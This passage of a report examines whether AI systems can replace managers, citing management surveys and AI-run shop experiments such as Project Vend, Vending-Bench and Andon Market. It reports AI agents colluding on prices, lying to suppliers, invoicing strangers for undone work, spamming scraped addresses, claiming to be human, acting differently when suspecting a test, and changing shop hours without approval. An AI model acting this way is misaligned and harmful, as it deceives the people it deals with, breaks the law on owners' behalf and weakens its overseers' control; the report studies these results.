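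Even if ownerless firms have these faults, owners might leave more and more decisions to machines because their rivals do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* and regard it as a danger to humanity. They argue that economies have served people partly because they depended on human labor. As AI systems become cheaper and better at making decisions, firms that keep slower human decision-makers lose ground to firms that do not. Each step may be sensible for the firm that takes it, but together they could leave people with little influence over the economy, even if some still owned shares on paper.

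The competitive pressure to remove humans depends on which decisions they keep. Suppose the shop's owner values her time at $100 an hour. Spending ten minutes approving each of 50 orders a week would take her 433 hours a year and cost about $43,000, more than the shop earns in its good year. A competitor that let its AI order freely would soon have lower prices. If she spends only 20 hours a year setting the shop's aims and budget and deciding whether to continue, the cost is $2,000, or half a percent of sales. Competition therefore gives her a strong reason to stop approving orders but only a weak one to give up the big decisions.

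That assumes she makes the big decisions about as well as the AI would. If she keeps opening shops in the wrong towns, those mistakes cost the firm more than her time does.

An owner can accept lower profits in return for control, as people often do when they work for themselves. If her business has no debts, she can do this for years. Directors of a company with many shareholders have less freedom, because a buyer who expects to earn more with AI in charge can offer to take the company over.

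The effects of accepting less also build up over time. Suppose two chains start at equal size. One keeps human control and grows by 5% a year, while the other does not and grows by 8%. After 30 years the first is more than four times its original size, but its share of their combined size has fallen from 50% to 30%. Its owner may be quite content, but that does not address Kulveit and colleagues' concern, which is about the whole economy. Laws that applied to both chains could address it, if governments were able to enforce them.

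None of this shows that firms with no owner would outperform firms whose owners leave nearly everything to AI. Both could use the same software, and an owner can also put in more money after a bad year. An ownerless firm might win by escaping tax, and Fagan quotes the economist Tyler Cowen asking why anyone would own an AI and pay tax if they could renounce ownership and keep using it. But that advantage would not make the firm more efficient, and collecting the tax would remove it.

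### Profit that nobody receives

A shop owner can spend her profit as she likes. An ownerless shop could save its profit for bad years or use it to open a second shop. The profit would also be some evidence that customers valued the goods at more than they cost to supply. But if the software's only instruction were to make money, it would have no point at which to stop, even after it had saved enough for bad years. It might keep opening shops with no one to enjoy the proceeds.

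The founder can avoid this by naming people to receive the money. Bayern suggests a company that gives grants to anyone who produces a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. People then benefit from the profit without controlling the company. The founder still decided who gets the profit, but she did so before she resigned, and nobody inside the company can revise that decision if computers start producing such proofs by the thousand.

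Closing the company raises the same difficulty. In the earlier example, the owner closed her failing shop because she would rather have $20,000 from the stock and fittings than risk another $50,000. An ownerless shop has nobody who wants the $20,000. If its instructions are to trade as long as it can pay its bills, it will spend its whole reserve before it closes. The founder could add a rule for closing and name someone to receive what is left, but she would have to write the rule before she knew what trouble the shop would face.

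## Are firms replacing managers with AI?

Many firms now use software for parts of a manager's job, and many have cut managers. It is much less clear that the software caused the cuts. Firms also cut managers to save money and to reverse heavy hiring earlier in the decade, and few studies can separate these causes.

### Software that does part of a supervisor's job

The best evidence on ordinary firms comes from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) uses it to study software that fully or partly automates tasks human managers traditionally do. The survey covered 15 uses of this software. Some instruct workers, for example by writing rotas or assigning clients. Others monitor things like working time, location or the tone of phone calls. The rest evaluate workers by setting targets,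 ranking people, or rewarding and penalising performance.

| Share of managers whose firms use the software | Any use | To instruct | To monitor | To evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

American firms also use it in more ways. According to the OECD, 76% of American managers reported at least ten of the 15 uses, while European firms most often had between three and five.

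These figures are a poor guide to how many firms have AI managers. The tools need not involve AI, and the definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so an electronic time clock might count. A firm counts as an adopter if it has just one of the 15 tools. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that most such software in Europe assists human managers rather than fully automating their decisions.

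Firms are more cautious when a decision could hurt a worker. Across the six countries, 23% used software to reward good performance but only 14% used it to penalise poor performance. Laws on automated dismissal may be one reason, though the OECD also mentions the attitudes of firms and workers. None of the 15 uses involves deciding how much money the firm commits or whether a branch stays open.

The survey gives some support to the idea that firms adopt management software when it is cheap and good enough. In every country, managers at firms without it gave high cost as the main reason for not using it. The second reason was staff resistance in Europe and Japan, and a lack of skills in the United States. Among managers who used the software, 60% thought it improved their own decisions, partly because they had more information and could decide faster. These opinions are weak evidence of performance,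 because the survey did not measure how the decisions turned out.

The most common complaint, from 28% of users, was that nobody knew who was accountable when a decision was wrong. Almost as many could not follow the software's reasoning. A supervisor who has to defend a rota she cannot explain is much like the people in Elish's "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for systems they barely control.

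### How often AI decides alone

Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, asked about authority more directly. Their spring 2025 survey for MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG drew 2,102 responses from 116 countries. Only 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority in their organisation, but 35% expected this within three years. Just 5% said AI acted as a boss.

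Ferreira and Li's 54% figure for the heaviest users of AI agents comes from another question in this survey, about where organisations were investing. At organisations with some AI agents, only 25% of respondents reported investing in AI that both decides and implements. Even among the heaviest users, more respondents (79%) reported investing in AI that supplies insights to a human decision-maker.

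We cannot tell from the survey how many firms let AI decide and act alone. It counted respondents rather than firms, and an organisation can invest in a system that never works. The survey also did not distinguish between an AI system that dismisses employees and one that sorts their email. Still, it suggests that few firms let AI decide and act alone in early 2025. The number is probably higher now, because AI agents have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026 Ferreira and Li still described AI agents that independently analyse complex business decisions as rare, but they noted that firms were already using agents for narrower work such as processing insurance claims and managing inventory, the latter a large part of a shop manager's job.

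Among the heaviest users in the survey, 45% expected AI to reduce the layers of middle management within three years, compared with 30% at organisations with no plans to use AI agents. Much of the expected reduction therefore does not seem to depend on agents. BCG sponsored the research and also sells advice on adopting AI, which is a reason for some caution about the survey's forecasts.

### Do firms that invest in AI have fewer managers?

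In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) used online résumés covering about 64% of full-time American workers to measure how many employees at each public company were AI specialists and how senior all its employees were. They counted someone as a specialist if their job description, patents, publications or awards included any of 67 AI-related terms. They excluded technology companies, which may be building AI for others, and compared the changes at each firm between 2010 and 2018.

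A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's share of AI specialists was associated with a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the share of junior employees and a fall of about 0.8 points each in the shares of middle and senior managers. Middle managers averaged about 20% of employees and senior managers 11%, so the middle share fell by about 4% and the senior share by a proportionally larger 7%. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, middle managers are the most exposed only under certain conditions.

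The results hardly changed when Babina and colleagues controlled for each firm's size, research spending and local workforce in 2010. This makes it less likely that the firms investing in AI were simply different from the start. But these controls would not account for a new chief executive who arrived in 2014, hired data scientists and removed a layer of managers to save money. The study ended in 2018, so a reversal of hiring during the pandemic cannot explain its results. We can also learn little from it about recent AI systems, which can write a rota or answer a complaint.

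The share of managers can fall without any of them losing their jobs. In earlier work, the same researchers found that firms investing in AI also took on more staff. If a company with 1,000 employees keeps all 200 of its middle managers and hires 42 junior staff, the middle managers' share falls from 20% to 19.2%, which would account for the whole effect.

Even where firms have fewer managers, AI may not be doing the managers' work. Babina and colleagues suggest that AI helps junior staff solve more problems themselves. In the earlier example from Ide and Talamàs's model, a manager had time to help five workers who could each solve 60% of their problems. If an AI tool lets them solve 80%, each worker brings her half as many problems and she can help ten. The firm then needs half as many managers, although AI has not taken over any management decisions.

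Ordinary software can have a similar effect. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam, 2026) covers 3,017 public companies from 2010 to 2019. Some adopted collaboration software such as JIRA, which teams use to share and track their work. These companies reduced managers as a share of employees by 3.2% compared with firms that had not adopted it. A firm with 200 managers and a constant workforce would lose about six.

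This before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of a technology better than Babina and colleagues' method does, though a firm may well buy collaboration software as part of a wider reorganisation. The comparison also makes results about AI harder to interpret, because firms that invest in AI have probably bought collaboration software too.

### Payrolls, job advertisements and company announcements

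More recent figures show larger changes, but the cause is harder to identify. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reports data from the payroll company Gusto on 8,500 small businesses, which had nearly six workers per manager, up from a little over three in 2019. In many cases, a manager left and a colleague took over the team, which saves a salary whether or not the firm uses AI.

SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, gives a much higher ratio of about 15 employees per manager, up from five in 2017. Yet *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) reports that middle managers are still a growing share of the American workforce. These figures most likely differ because they cover different firms and count different people as managers.

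The workforce data company Revelio Labs found that job advertisements for middle managers in October 2024 were still 42% below their April 2022 level, according to Slashdot's *Middle Manager Hiring Has Plunged*. Quartz gives the same figure for late 2025. If both dates are right, these advertisements did not fall further over a year in which AI improved quickly.

April 2022 is also a misleading starting point because advertisements for middle managers peaked that month, during a hiring boom and seven months before the release of ChatGPT. A return to normal hiring could explain much of the fall, but not all of it, because advertisements for other jobs had recovered by October 2024 while those for managers had not. Cost cutting could account for that difference as easily as AI could. Meta, Citigroup, UPS and Amazon all said they were cutting management to become more efficient.

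Revelio Labs' *AI is increasing the value of leadership* (2026) presents evidence that AI is not simply replacing managers. Job advertisements that asked for leadership skills fell by 8% in a year, compared with 20% for other advertisements. Requests for these skills increased most in middle management, and more in occupations where AI can do more of the work. However, firms that hire fewer people may just expect more from each of them, and many jobs that require leadership skills are not management jobs.

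Companies' own explanations are also hard to interpret. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among the companies cutting middle management as AI changes how they work. In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, told staff that AI was letting companies innovate much faster and that Amazon needed fewer layers to keep up. Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really about money or, for the moment, AI. He blamed the company's culture and said rapid growth had left it with too many layers. More than a year earlier, he had asked each part of the company to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15%. Neither executive said that an AI system was making the decisions that the departed managers used to make.

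AlgeriaTech's *The Prediction That Became Reality* describes Meta's cuts as more explicitly driven by AI and reports that output per engineer has risen by 30% since early 2025. But this increase suggests that AI is helping engineers write code, not that it is managing them. Companies may also like to attribute cuts to AI, because investors would probably rather hear about new technology than hiring mistakes.

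Slack-Jorgensen reports that the research firm Gartner predicted one in five companies would use AI to eliminate more than half of their middle management jobs by 2026. None of the figures above shows AI causing cuts close to that scale.

### What an AI manager would have to match

A firm that replaces its managers loses whatever the good ones were adding. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a 2023 study in which Robert Metcalfe, Alexandre Sollaci and Chad Syverson tracked managers who moved between stores within a British and an American retail chain. Replacing a below-average manager with an above-average one raised productivity by about as much as adding a fifth employee to a team of four. The researchers could not explain what made the best managers good, and pay, gender and length of service did not predict it.

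The economist Virginia Minni studied records from 2011 to 2021 at a consumer goods company with more than 200,000 employees. She identified "highflyers", the quarter or so of managers who were promoted unusually young. Seven years after a highflyer took over a team, its members had made 40% more sideways moves and earned 13% more. The gains lasted after the highflyer moved on. Minni concludes that good managers move people into jobs that suit them better, for example by noticing that someone in payroll would do well in sales.

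In the earlier example of a chain with twenty shops, an AI manager saved $45,000 per shop, so it could be worth using even if it managed less well than the best human. Suppose it replaces an above-average manager but performs like a below-average one. If each employee does work worth $35,000 a year, a shop with four employees loses a quarter of its output, or $35,000, so the AI is still cheaper. A shop with ten employees loses $87,500, which is more than the AI saves, so the owner should keep her manager.

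Minni expects firms to have "AI-assisted managers" rather than no managers at all. She thinks AI may become good at predicting which job would suit someone, but considers it an open question whether AI could manage better than people do. The highflyers in her study spent nearly 20% more of the working day in one-to-one meetings than other managers did, and it is unclear how much of the benefit of those meetings would remain if the manager were software.

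Cutting some managers could also make the others worse at this part of the job. A manager who spends half an hour a week with each of five employees has two and a half hours of meetings. With fifteen employees she would have seven and a half, so AI would have to save her five hours of other work. Fortune (2026) warns that if managers have too many employees, firms may get neither efficiency nor mentoring. In Minni's study the benefits of managers built up over years, so a firm that cut its managers would save on salaries immediately but might not notice the lost benefits for a long time.

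### Tracking who decides

Most of these studies count managers, and the number of managers can change without any change in who makes the decisions. Gulati and colleagues point out that a firm's number of managers, its layers and its division of decision rights can vary independently. Suppose a chain dismisses ten of its twenty shop managers and has the rest run two shops each. Its payroll now lists half as many managers, even if it has never used AI. Another chain keeps all twenty managers, but an AI system sets the prices, orders the stock and writes the rotas, and the managers approve whatever it proposes. Its payroll is unchanged, although AI now does most of the managing.

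To tell these chains apart, researchers would have to record who proposes and who approves each kind of decision, before and after an AI system arrives. They could adapt Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen's survey of how much headquarters let plant managers decide, asking instead how much an ordering system may spend without approval, or whether it can drop a supplier. If a chain introduced the system in a few shops at a time, in random order, researchers could also separate its effects from those of a general drive to cut costs.

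They would also need to know how often managers change what the system proposes. If managers accept 98% of its rotas, the rotas may be very good, or the managers may have stopped reading them. With the chain's permission, researchers could test this by adding a few bad rotas and checking whether managers correct them.

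## Can an AI run a business at a profit?

Since early 2025, several companies have tested AI systems by giving them a small business, or the money to start one, and telling them to make a profit. The best systems now earn thousands of dollars a year in a simulation, but they have done much worse at starting real businesses.

The results depend partly on what "profit" includes and whether the money is real or simulated. Suppose an AI runs a real vending machine that sells $14,000 of snacks in a year, and the snacks cost $9,000 (all figures are invented). If the owner's friends restock the machine for free, she may think of the remaining $5,000 as profit. If she pays someone $25 an hour for three hours a week, restocking costs $3,900 a year. The fee for using the AI might be another $800, which leaves $300. But the machine cost her $5,000 and will last ten years, so it loses $500 of its value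 each year, which turns the $300 profit into a $200 loss. Even if she broke even, she would earn no return on her $5,000, which she could have lent out at 5%.

### A fridge in an office

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the office's messaging system. It could search the web and email a wholesaler, which was really Andon Labs. Andon's staff also restocked the shop.

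Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also claimed for a day or so to be a person, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

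Customers could easily talk Claudius into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A 25% discount loses money on any item that cost the shop more than three-quarters of its normal selling price. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic said it would not have hired Claudius, but still thought AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon. It expected better tools and models to fix many of the mistakes, and noted that an AI manager would only have to compete with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. Banerjee and colleagues state essentially the same cost condition mathematically. The condition is fairly easy to meet for an office fridge, because nobody would pay a full-time manager to run one. AI might therefore make it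 worthwhile to run some businesses that are too small to support a human manager, a possibility Anthropic also raised.

### Better tools and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, for which the two companies changed several things at once. They moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave it software to track customers, a browser to compare suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also now collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

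Claudius also got a boss, another AI agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But while Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which can cost more than discounts. Taking 20% off a $10 item costs the shop $2, while refunding it costs $10.

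Some of those customers may have deserved a refund, so the approval rate alone does not prove that Seymour was a bad boss. Still, Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money despite its chief executive. Anthropic also sometimes found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, which helps explain why it was a poor check. Suppose customers make 1,000 unjustified requests and Claudius rejects 90% of them. The other 100 go to the boss for approval. A boss that was just as accurate but made unrelated mistakes would reject 90 of those and approve ten. A boss running on the same model may approve nearly all 100, because whatever persuaded Claudius is likely to work again. Anthropic thinks many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful, and Seymour had the same training.

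A second copy of the AI can still catch random slips, such as a misread price, and different instructions can make it stricter. But Fama and Jensen recommend separating decision control from decision management, and an owner who relies on a second copy to do this may not achieve it in practice.

Anthropic gives more of the credit to procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices and promised waits increased, but both became more realistic. Such a procedure can work where a boss fails because it makes the system look up facts, such as a supplier's price, that do not depend on its wish to please the customer. However, nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions changed over the same period and Anthropic's employees were also getting tired of asking for discounts.

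### The help Claudius still needed

In phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to make payments, so that it would always check with a human before buying. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and intervened when a customer had misled the agents. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

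On another occasion, an employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that many colleagues had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg". The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius confused choosing a name with choosing a boss, and announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to reverse this and put Seymour in charge. A malicious customer could have used the same confusion to approve his own refunds.

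Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated it into giving away all of its stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

These interventions make the shop's profit hard to interpret. The shop may have paid for restocking: Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines with over $14,000 in sales, says that the company may help with ordering and physical tasks for a fee. But the shop presumably did not pay the employees who explained onion law to it. Two hours of such help a week at $60 an hour would cost a business $6,240 a year. At one point Seymour's target was $15,000 of sales in a quarter. Meeting that target all year with a 50% margin would have left the shop $30,000 to cover that help and all its other costs. So phase two is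 good evidence that the newer system could sell snacks for more than they cost, but weak evidence that the business was profitable after all costs, including human help.

### A simulated year

Simulations let researchers give different models the same business to run. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes one that Andon Labs created before Project Vend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes failed badly. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck on something irrelevant, and rarely recovered.

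Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The model finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, reliable ones can go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model is unable to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

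Vending-Bench scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged just over $8,000, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. By 24 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Grok 4.3 lost most of its starting money and finished with $35, but its successor, Grok 4.7, averaged $10,537. The best models now work steadily through the whole year, so the breakdowns of early 2025 are a poor guide to what they can do.

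These dollars are imaginary, but the fees for using the models are real. The table subtracts each model's starting $500 and the fee for a run, in case the balance does not already reflect that fee. It also subtracts an invented $5,200 a year for a person to restock the machine, which models in the simulation do with a software command.

| Model | Final balance | Fee for a run | Profit after the fee | Profit after restocking |
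|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 | $9,005 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 | $8,624 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 | $3,059 |

All three would still make a profit after these deductions. GPT-6 Sol costs so much less to use than Astra that their profits would be nearly equal, and with so few runs the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 a year, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* uses as a measure of skilled human performance. Astra made about a quarter of that. The comparison would be more convincing if experienced shopkeepers had run the same vending machine, since they might also fall well short of $63,000. An owner choosing between a person and an AI needs to know how much the machine would make with the person running it.

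A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recalled details of the paper on the simulation and suspected that failed suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test. It bargained weakly and missed wholesale prices because it placed small orders. It might do better in a real shop, where it would have less reason to be suspicious. But a model that wrongly suspected a test there might ignore a real complaint.

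### Price fixing and lies

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and compete for customers. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each has its own score. In a July 2026 game, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. In September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 over four games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which each made about $8,000.

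Some models tried to make money by agreeing on prices. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the July experiment, in which all three models bought drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

A simple example shows how both steps could raise profits. Suppose 90 customers a day buy from whichever machine is cheapest. If every model charges $2.15, each sells 30 drinks and makes a profit of $19.50. If Sol charges a cent less, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, until its rivals respond. In the United States, competing shops that agree on a minimum price break antitrust law even if one of them then charges less. A real owner could therefore be sued over an agreement her AI manager made without her knowledge, even if the AI planned to break it.

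A model's conduct can change from one version to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on earlier Claude models that had shown deceptive and power-seeking behaviour, but that Claude Fable 5 moved back towards that behaviour. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, but Andon Labs found that its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time. An owner whose vendor updates its model could therefore get a more or less law-abiding manager without asking for one.

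Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run it was paying $1.35 for each soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Andon Labs had told the models it would judge them solely on their bank balance, which may have encouraged such conduct. However, Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, so a model does not have to lie to do well. In a real business, lies like these might raise the first year's profit but later drive away the owner's best supplier.

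### Finding customers

In the simulation, people walk past the machine and buy things if they find the price acceptable. Claudius also had an office full of customers who knew about its shop and enjoyed talking to it. A new business usually has to find its customers, and AI systems have so far been bad at this.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), researchers gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. The models had used about $2,800 of computing and spent another $360. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Most of the models were inactive for much of the time.

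*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a larger test by Andon Labs, with newer models and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. They had bank accounts, debit cards and websites, and could advertise but not send unsolicited messages. They had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

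| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. Together they lost $2,742, about 18% of the $15,000 they started with, not counting computing costs. Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing buyers. Fable sold printed funeral programmes and reports for building permits, but spent more on finding customers than those customers paid.

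About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with around 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched that rate, with the same average sale and no extra costs, its revenue would have been about $1,642 and it would have nearly broken even, with an average loss of $14. Few new businesses run by people would make a profit in their first 77 hours either. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether these businesses could have become profitable after a few months, when setup costs would matter less.

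In a longer trial, the company opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an AI in charge. The shop was losing money as of September, according to Slashdot.

### Buying a company for an AI to run

An AI that takes over an existing company does not have to find its first customers. Skyfall AI, a startup based in Toronto and San Francisco, announced in July 2026 that it planned to buy a business for up to $1 million and install an AI chief executive, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). Its founders built Maluuba, which Microsoft bought for about $160 million in 2017, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*.

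Skyfall wants to buy a small company that sells online or provides software by subscription. The AI would run "much of the company", according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, which could still leave a good deal of the work to people. The founders say they first tested their system on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a computer game about managing an amusement park. Skyfall does not appear to have announced a purchase by early December 2026.

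The human resources publication UNLEASH (2026) objects that a company this small has very little organisation. It has no middle managers who might distort the chief executive's decisions, and few employees who might quietly ignore them. This is a fair objection to treating success as proof that AI could run a large company. It matters much less to the owner of a small company, who would learn more from this experiment than from another one with a vending machine.

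The experiment could also measure return on capital, which none of the vending tests did. Suppose Skyfall pays $1 million for a company that made $150,000 last year, after paying its chief executive $120,000. If the AI costs $20,000 a year and nothing else changes, profit rises to $250,000 and Skyfall's return rises from 15% to 25%. If the AI also makes mistakes that cost $130,000, profit falls to $120,000, a 12% return. The AI would still be running the company at a profit, but Skyfall would have earned more by keeping the human chief executive.

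One year might be too short to tell these outcomes apart. Customers who have paid for a year's subscription cannot all leave at once, so an AI that stopped improving the software would save money immediately but might lose those customers the following year.

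## Who decides in a shop managed by an AI?

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that Andon Labs opened in April 2026, is probably the best-documented case of an AI system managing people. The company gave an AI agent called Luna a budget and told it to open a shop. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says this way of running a business has zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026).

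Luna makes most of the everyday decisions. But people at Andon Labs funded the shop, set its aim and signed its lease, and they employ its staff. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker in August, it did so because someone at the company had raised the matter, and a person carried out the dismissal.

Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) lists the version at launch as Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed's account of the dismissal gives it as Opus 4.8. Both models are older than those in Andon Labs' latest tests, so newer systems may not repeat all of Luna's mistakes.

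### The aim and the losses

According to SFist, the founders gave Luna only two conditions, which were to spend less than $100,000 and to make a profit. They did not expect the shop to make much money, and seem to have wanted mainly to learn how an AI would behave as a boss. They could learn that even if the shop lost money, so the aim they gave Luna was narrower than their own. Luna could try to reduce the losses, but only the founders could judge whether the experiment was worth the losses.

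Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and attributes a slogan to "Luna, Owner". In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna also called itself the shop's owner, but said that it receives no pay and that Andon Labs Inc. fully owns the shop. If so, Andon Labs is the residual claimant and bears the losses. Luna's statements about its own powers are not always reliable. It told the interviewer that staff who formed a union would bargain with it, although Andon Labs is their legal employer.

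The shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200 by August, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the loss at $62,000 after four months, probably mistaking the remaining balance for the loss. It also gives the rent as $7,500 a month, so four months' rent would account for $30,000 of the $38,800 drop if it came out of Luna's budget. Petersson blamed the losses on Luna's lenient management and lack of business intuition. A better manager might well have lost less, but would still have had to pay the rent.

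Luna told Sherwood News that it was aiming for an average margin of about 35%. The shop is open 56 hours a week, according to its website. If one attendant covers all those hours at an assumed cost of $25 an hour, rent and wages come to about $13,600 a month. At a 35% margin, the shop has to sell about $1,275 of goods a day to cover those costs. Selling about seven tungsten cubes a day would also cover them. The cubes are a heavy novelty that Luna buys for $162 and sells for $225.

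In April Luna forecast that it could make a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. Luna had no salary that depended on keeping the shop open, so its forecast is a small piece of evidence that an AI manager can be too optimistic even without that motive. An owner who relied on the forecast when deciding whether to invest more money would have been badly misled.

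### What Luna may spend

Luna has a company card and can buy ordinary goods without asking anyone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna once bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it did not need on the shop floor. It also bought $700 of prints of its own art, and some misprinted mugs. These mistakes cost little, with the prints coming to less than three days' rent.

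Luna calls its human overseers its "board" and says it asks them to approve large capital spending and changes to opening hours or policy. One of them, Leah Stamm, handles the finances and approves certain items. By Luna's account, she told it early on to stop deferring every decision about prices and stock, and later asked why it kept reordering bottled water. Luna says it then realised that the shop could offer free tap water, and cancelled the order.

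Luna seems to have made at least one change to the opening hours without referring it to the board. An employee asked for a day off to attend a friend's graduation, but nobody else could cover the shift. Even the employee thought it better to work, but Luna insisted on granting the leave and the shop stayed shut that day, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026).

Luna's control over the staff's spending was also incomplete. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) describes a worker who asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval. It had the formal authority to refuse, but the worker, who was physically in the shop, bought the snacks anyway.

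### The lease and the staff

Petersson and his co-founder Axel Backlund signed a three-year lease for the shop, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. The rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the full lease, so Andon Labs would still owe a lot of rent if Luna spent its whole budget. At the rate of loss up to August, the remaining $61,200 would last about another six to eight months. Unless sales improved, Andon Labs would then have to put in more money or close the shop.

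Closing the shop permanently is presumably the company's decision, since it owns the business and has to deal with the landlord. The company also runs the computers that Luna depends on, so it could replace Luna without closing the shop. It had not done so by December 2026, when KQED reported from the shop and asked Luna questions.

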